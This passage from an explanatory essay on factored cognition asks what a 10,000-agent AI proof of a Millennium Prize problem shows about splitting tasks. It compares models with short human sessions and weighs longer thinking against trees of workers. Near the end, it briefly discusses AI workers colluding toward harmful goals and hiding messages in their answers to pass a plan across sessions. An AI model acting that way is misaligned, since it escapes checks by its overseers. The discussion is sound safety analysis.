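An agent could therefore think at length before it had to explain anything to the others. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model's context window. If it was similar to GPT-5's, each agent produced enough text to fill it almost 50 times and must have relied on notes or summaries. The agents may have resembled a chain of workers, but each worker could write as much text as a long book before handing over to the next.

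OpenAI hasn't explained how the agents in the successful group divided the work on the proof. They may have formed something like a tree in which some agents set questions for others. Or most may have pursued ideas that failed, while a few found the approach that worked. It isn't clear whether the group would have found the proof without the other 9,900 agents.

OpenAI also didn't report how far one agent would have got alone. At the same speed, a single agent would have taken about 100 years to produce as much text, so the team of agents saved time. Testing whether teamwork did more than that would require comparing the team with a single agent that had no time limit, and with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate.

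People had also done some of the most important splitting of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the solution relied heavily on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed, but the outside force in their version wasn't smooth. The remaining task was to find a similar construction with a smooth force, which was still extremely hard but much more specific than the original question.

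The origin of the later ideas is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used OpenAI's models on closely related problems, suggested that the company might have benefited from his work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before he released it. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

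The work was expensive for mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. 10,000 agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 hours of work, about 270 times as many as Bernstein's three flash organisations used.

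The team met the third standard by solving this problem, which no human expert had managed to solve. But each agent ran on a model far better at mathematics than most people. The success shows that a large team of such agents can outperform the best human experts, though not how much of the team's ability came from dividing the work.

### How these workers differ from people in short sessions

Even a detailed record of the agents' messages wouldn't settle the factored cognition hypothesis, which is about what people can do in ten-minute sessions. Language models start each session with knowledge that no one person has. Unlike the workers in Yudkowsky's example, a current model has already learned calculus and much of the mathematics published since. It may immediately recognise Pell's equation in the puzzle about house numbers and so not need a tree to rediscover it.

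Developers will build their trees from models anyway, so experiments with models should be taken seriously as evidence about what AI systems will be able to do. But if a tree succeeds because every worker has already studied the subject, its success doesn't resolve the objection that short sessions leave no time for study, since the developer has moved the studying into the model's training.

How the models are trained also matters for safety. Christiano's plan relies on workers that imitate people, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct answer or a working program. In Cotra's trade-off, this gives up some of the reassurance that comes from imitation. The success of a team of these models therefore isn't evidence that a tree of faithful imitators would do equally well.

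Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps could make AI systems safer even without imitation. A model that sees only one step has little influence and little chance to work with others towards a harmful goal, and people can check its work more easily. This argument is plausible for the Towers of Hanoi, but for less mechanical tasks it faces the same problem as a tree of people who act as transistors.

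The failures are in some ways easier to apply to people than the successes. Wu's model misunderstood a request for a dance because it couldn't see the rest of the chapter, and a person with only that passage could easily make the same mistake. Zhang's model split mathematics problems badly although it knew far more mathematics than an average participant in Ought's trials. Knowledge alone may not be enough to split a problem well, so people who know less probably need help too. But models also fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as making repeated mistakes in code, so a poor result for a model doesn't always mean people would do badly.

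### Thinking for longer instead of building a tree

The success of agents with long sessions raises an older question about why anyone would limit workers to ten minutes. In 2019, someone on a discussion forum imagined a model trained to give the answer an average person would reach after thinking for ten minutes. The operator could change the thinking time to any length, with the cost rising in proportion. The poster asked whether there would be any reason to build a tree instead of asking for the answer the person would reach after 1,000 days.

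One reply was that the ten-minute limit is mainly meant to save money, because long samples of human work are hard to collect. On this view, the limit only has to give a worker enough time to do something useful after reading the question. If a model could already think like a person for 1,000 days, the shortage of examples would no longer be a reason to use a tree.

The harder issue is whether a model could learn to do this from short examples. The questioner imagined a model that simulates something like a brain one small step at a time, so running it for longer would just mean taking more steps. The person who replied doubted this would work, because someone who has thought about a problem for a year may think in ways that never occur in the first ten minutes.

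A model that has learned the steps of multiplication from small numbers can use the same steps on large ones. But short straight lines fitted to the curve y = x³, using only points between 0 and 1, may match it very well there and still be useless at x = 10. Short examples may be enough if long thought is like multiplication. If it is more like the curve, the model also needs examples from later in the process, or some other way to learn what happens there.

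Developers have since found ways to train models to think for longer without recording anyone for 1,000 days. As the person who asked the question pointed out, much of the text that models learn from is already the result of long thought. A physics paper that takes ten minutes to read may have taken a year to write. In reinforcement learning, a model can also try many long lines of reasoning on a problem with a checkable answer, and training strengthens those that succeed. Ten-minute samples are therefore no longer the only practical source of training data, which removes one of the original reasons for using a tree.

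Splitting a task can still help models that think for longer. GPT-5's performance fell as its inputs grew, even before they filled its context window, and the helpers in Zhang's study improved its results on tasks where every entry mattered. The teams in Kim's study gained most when agents could search in several places at once. In the Minecraft tasks, one agent that remembered everything it had done did better than a team. An ordinary developer can therefore use a tree for particular tasks and let each worker run for as long as it remains useful.

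Someone who wants the tree for safety has another reason to split the work. The person who replied in 2019 thought the safety benefit came less from the time limit than from a rule that each worker must only try to answer its question, without hiding messages for other workers in the answer. Workers who break this rule can pass a plan between even very short sessions. A model that thinks for 1,000 days can keep the whole plan to itself without hiding any messages.
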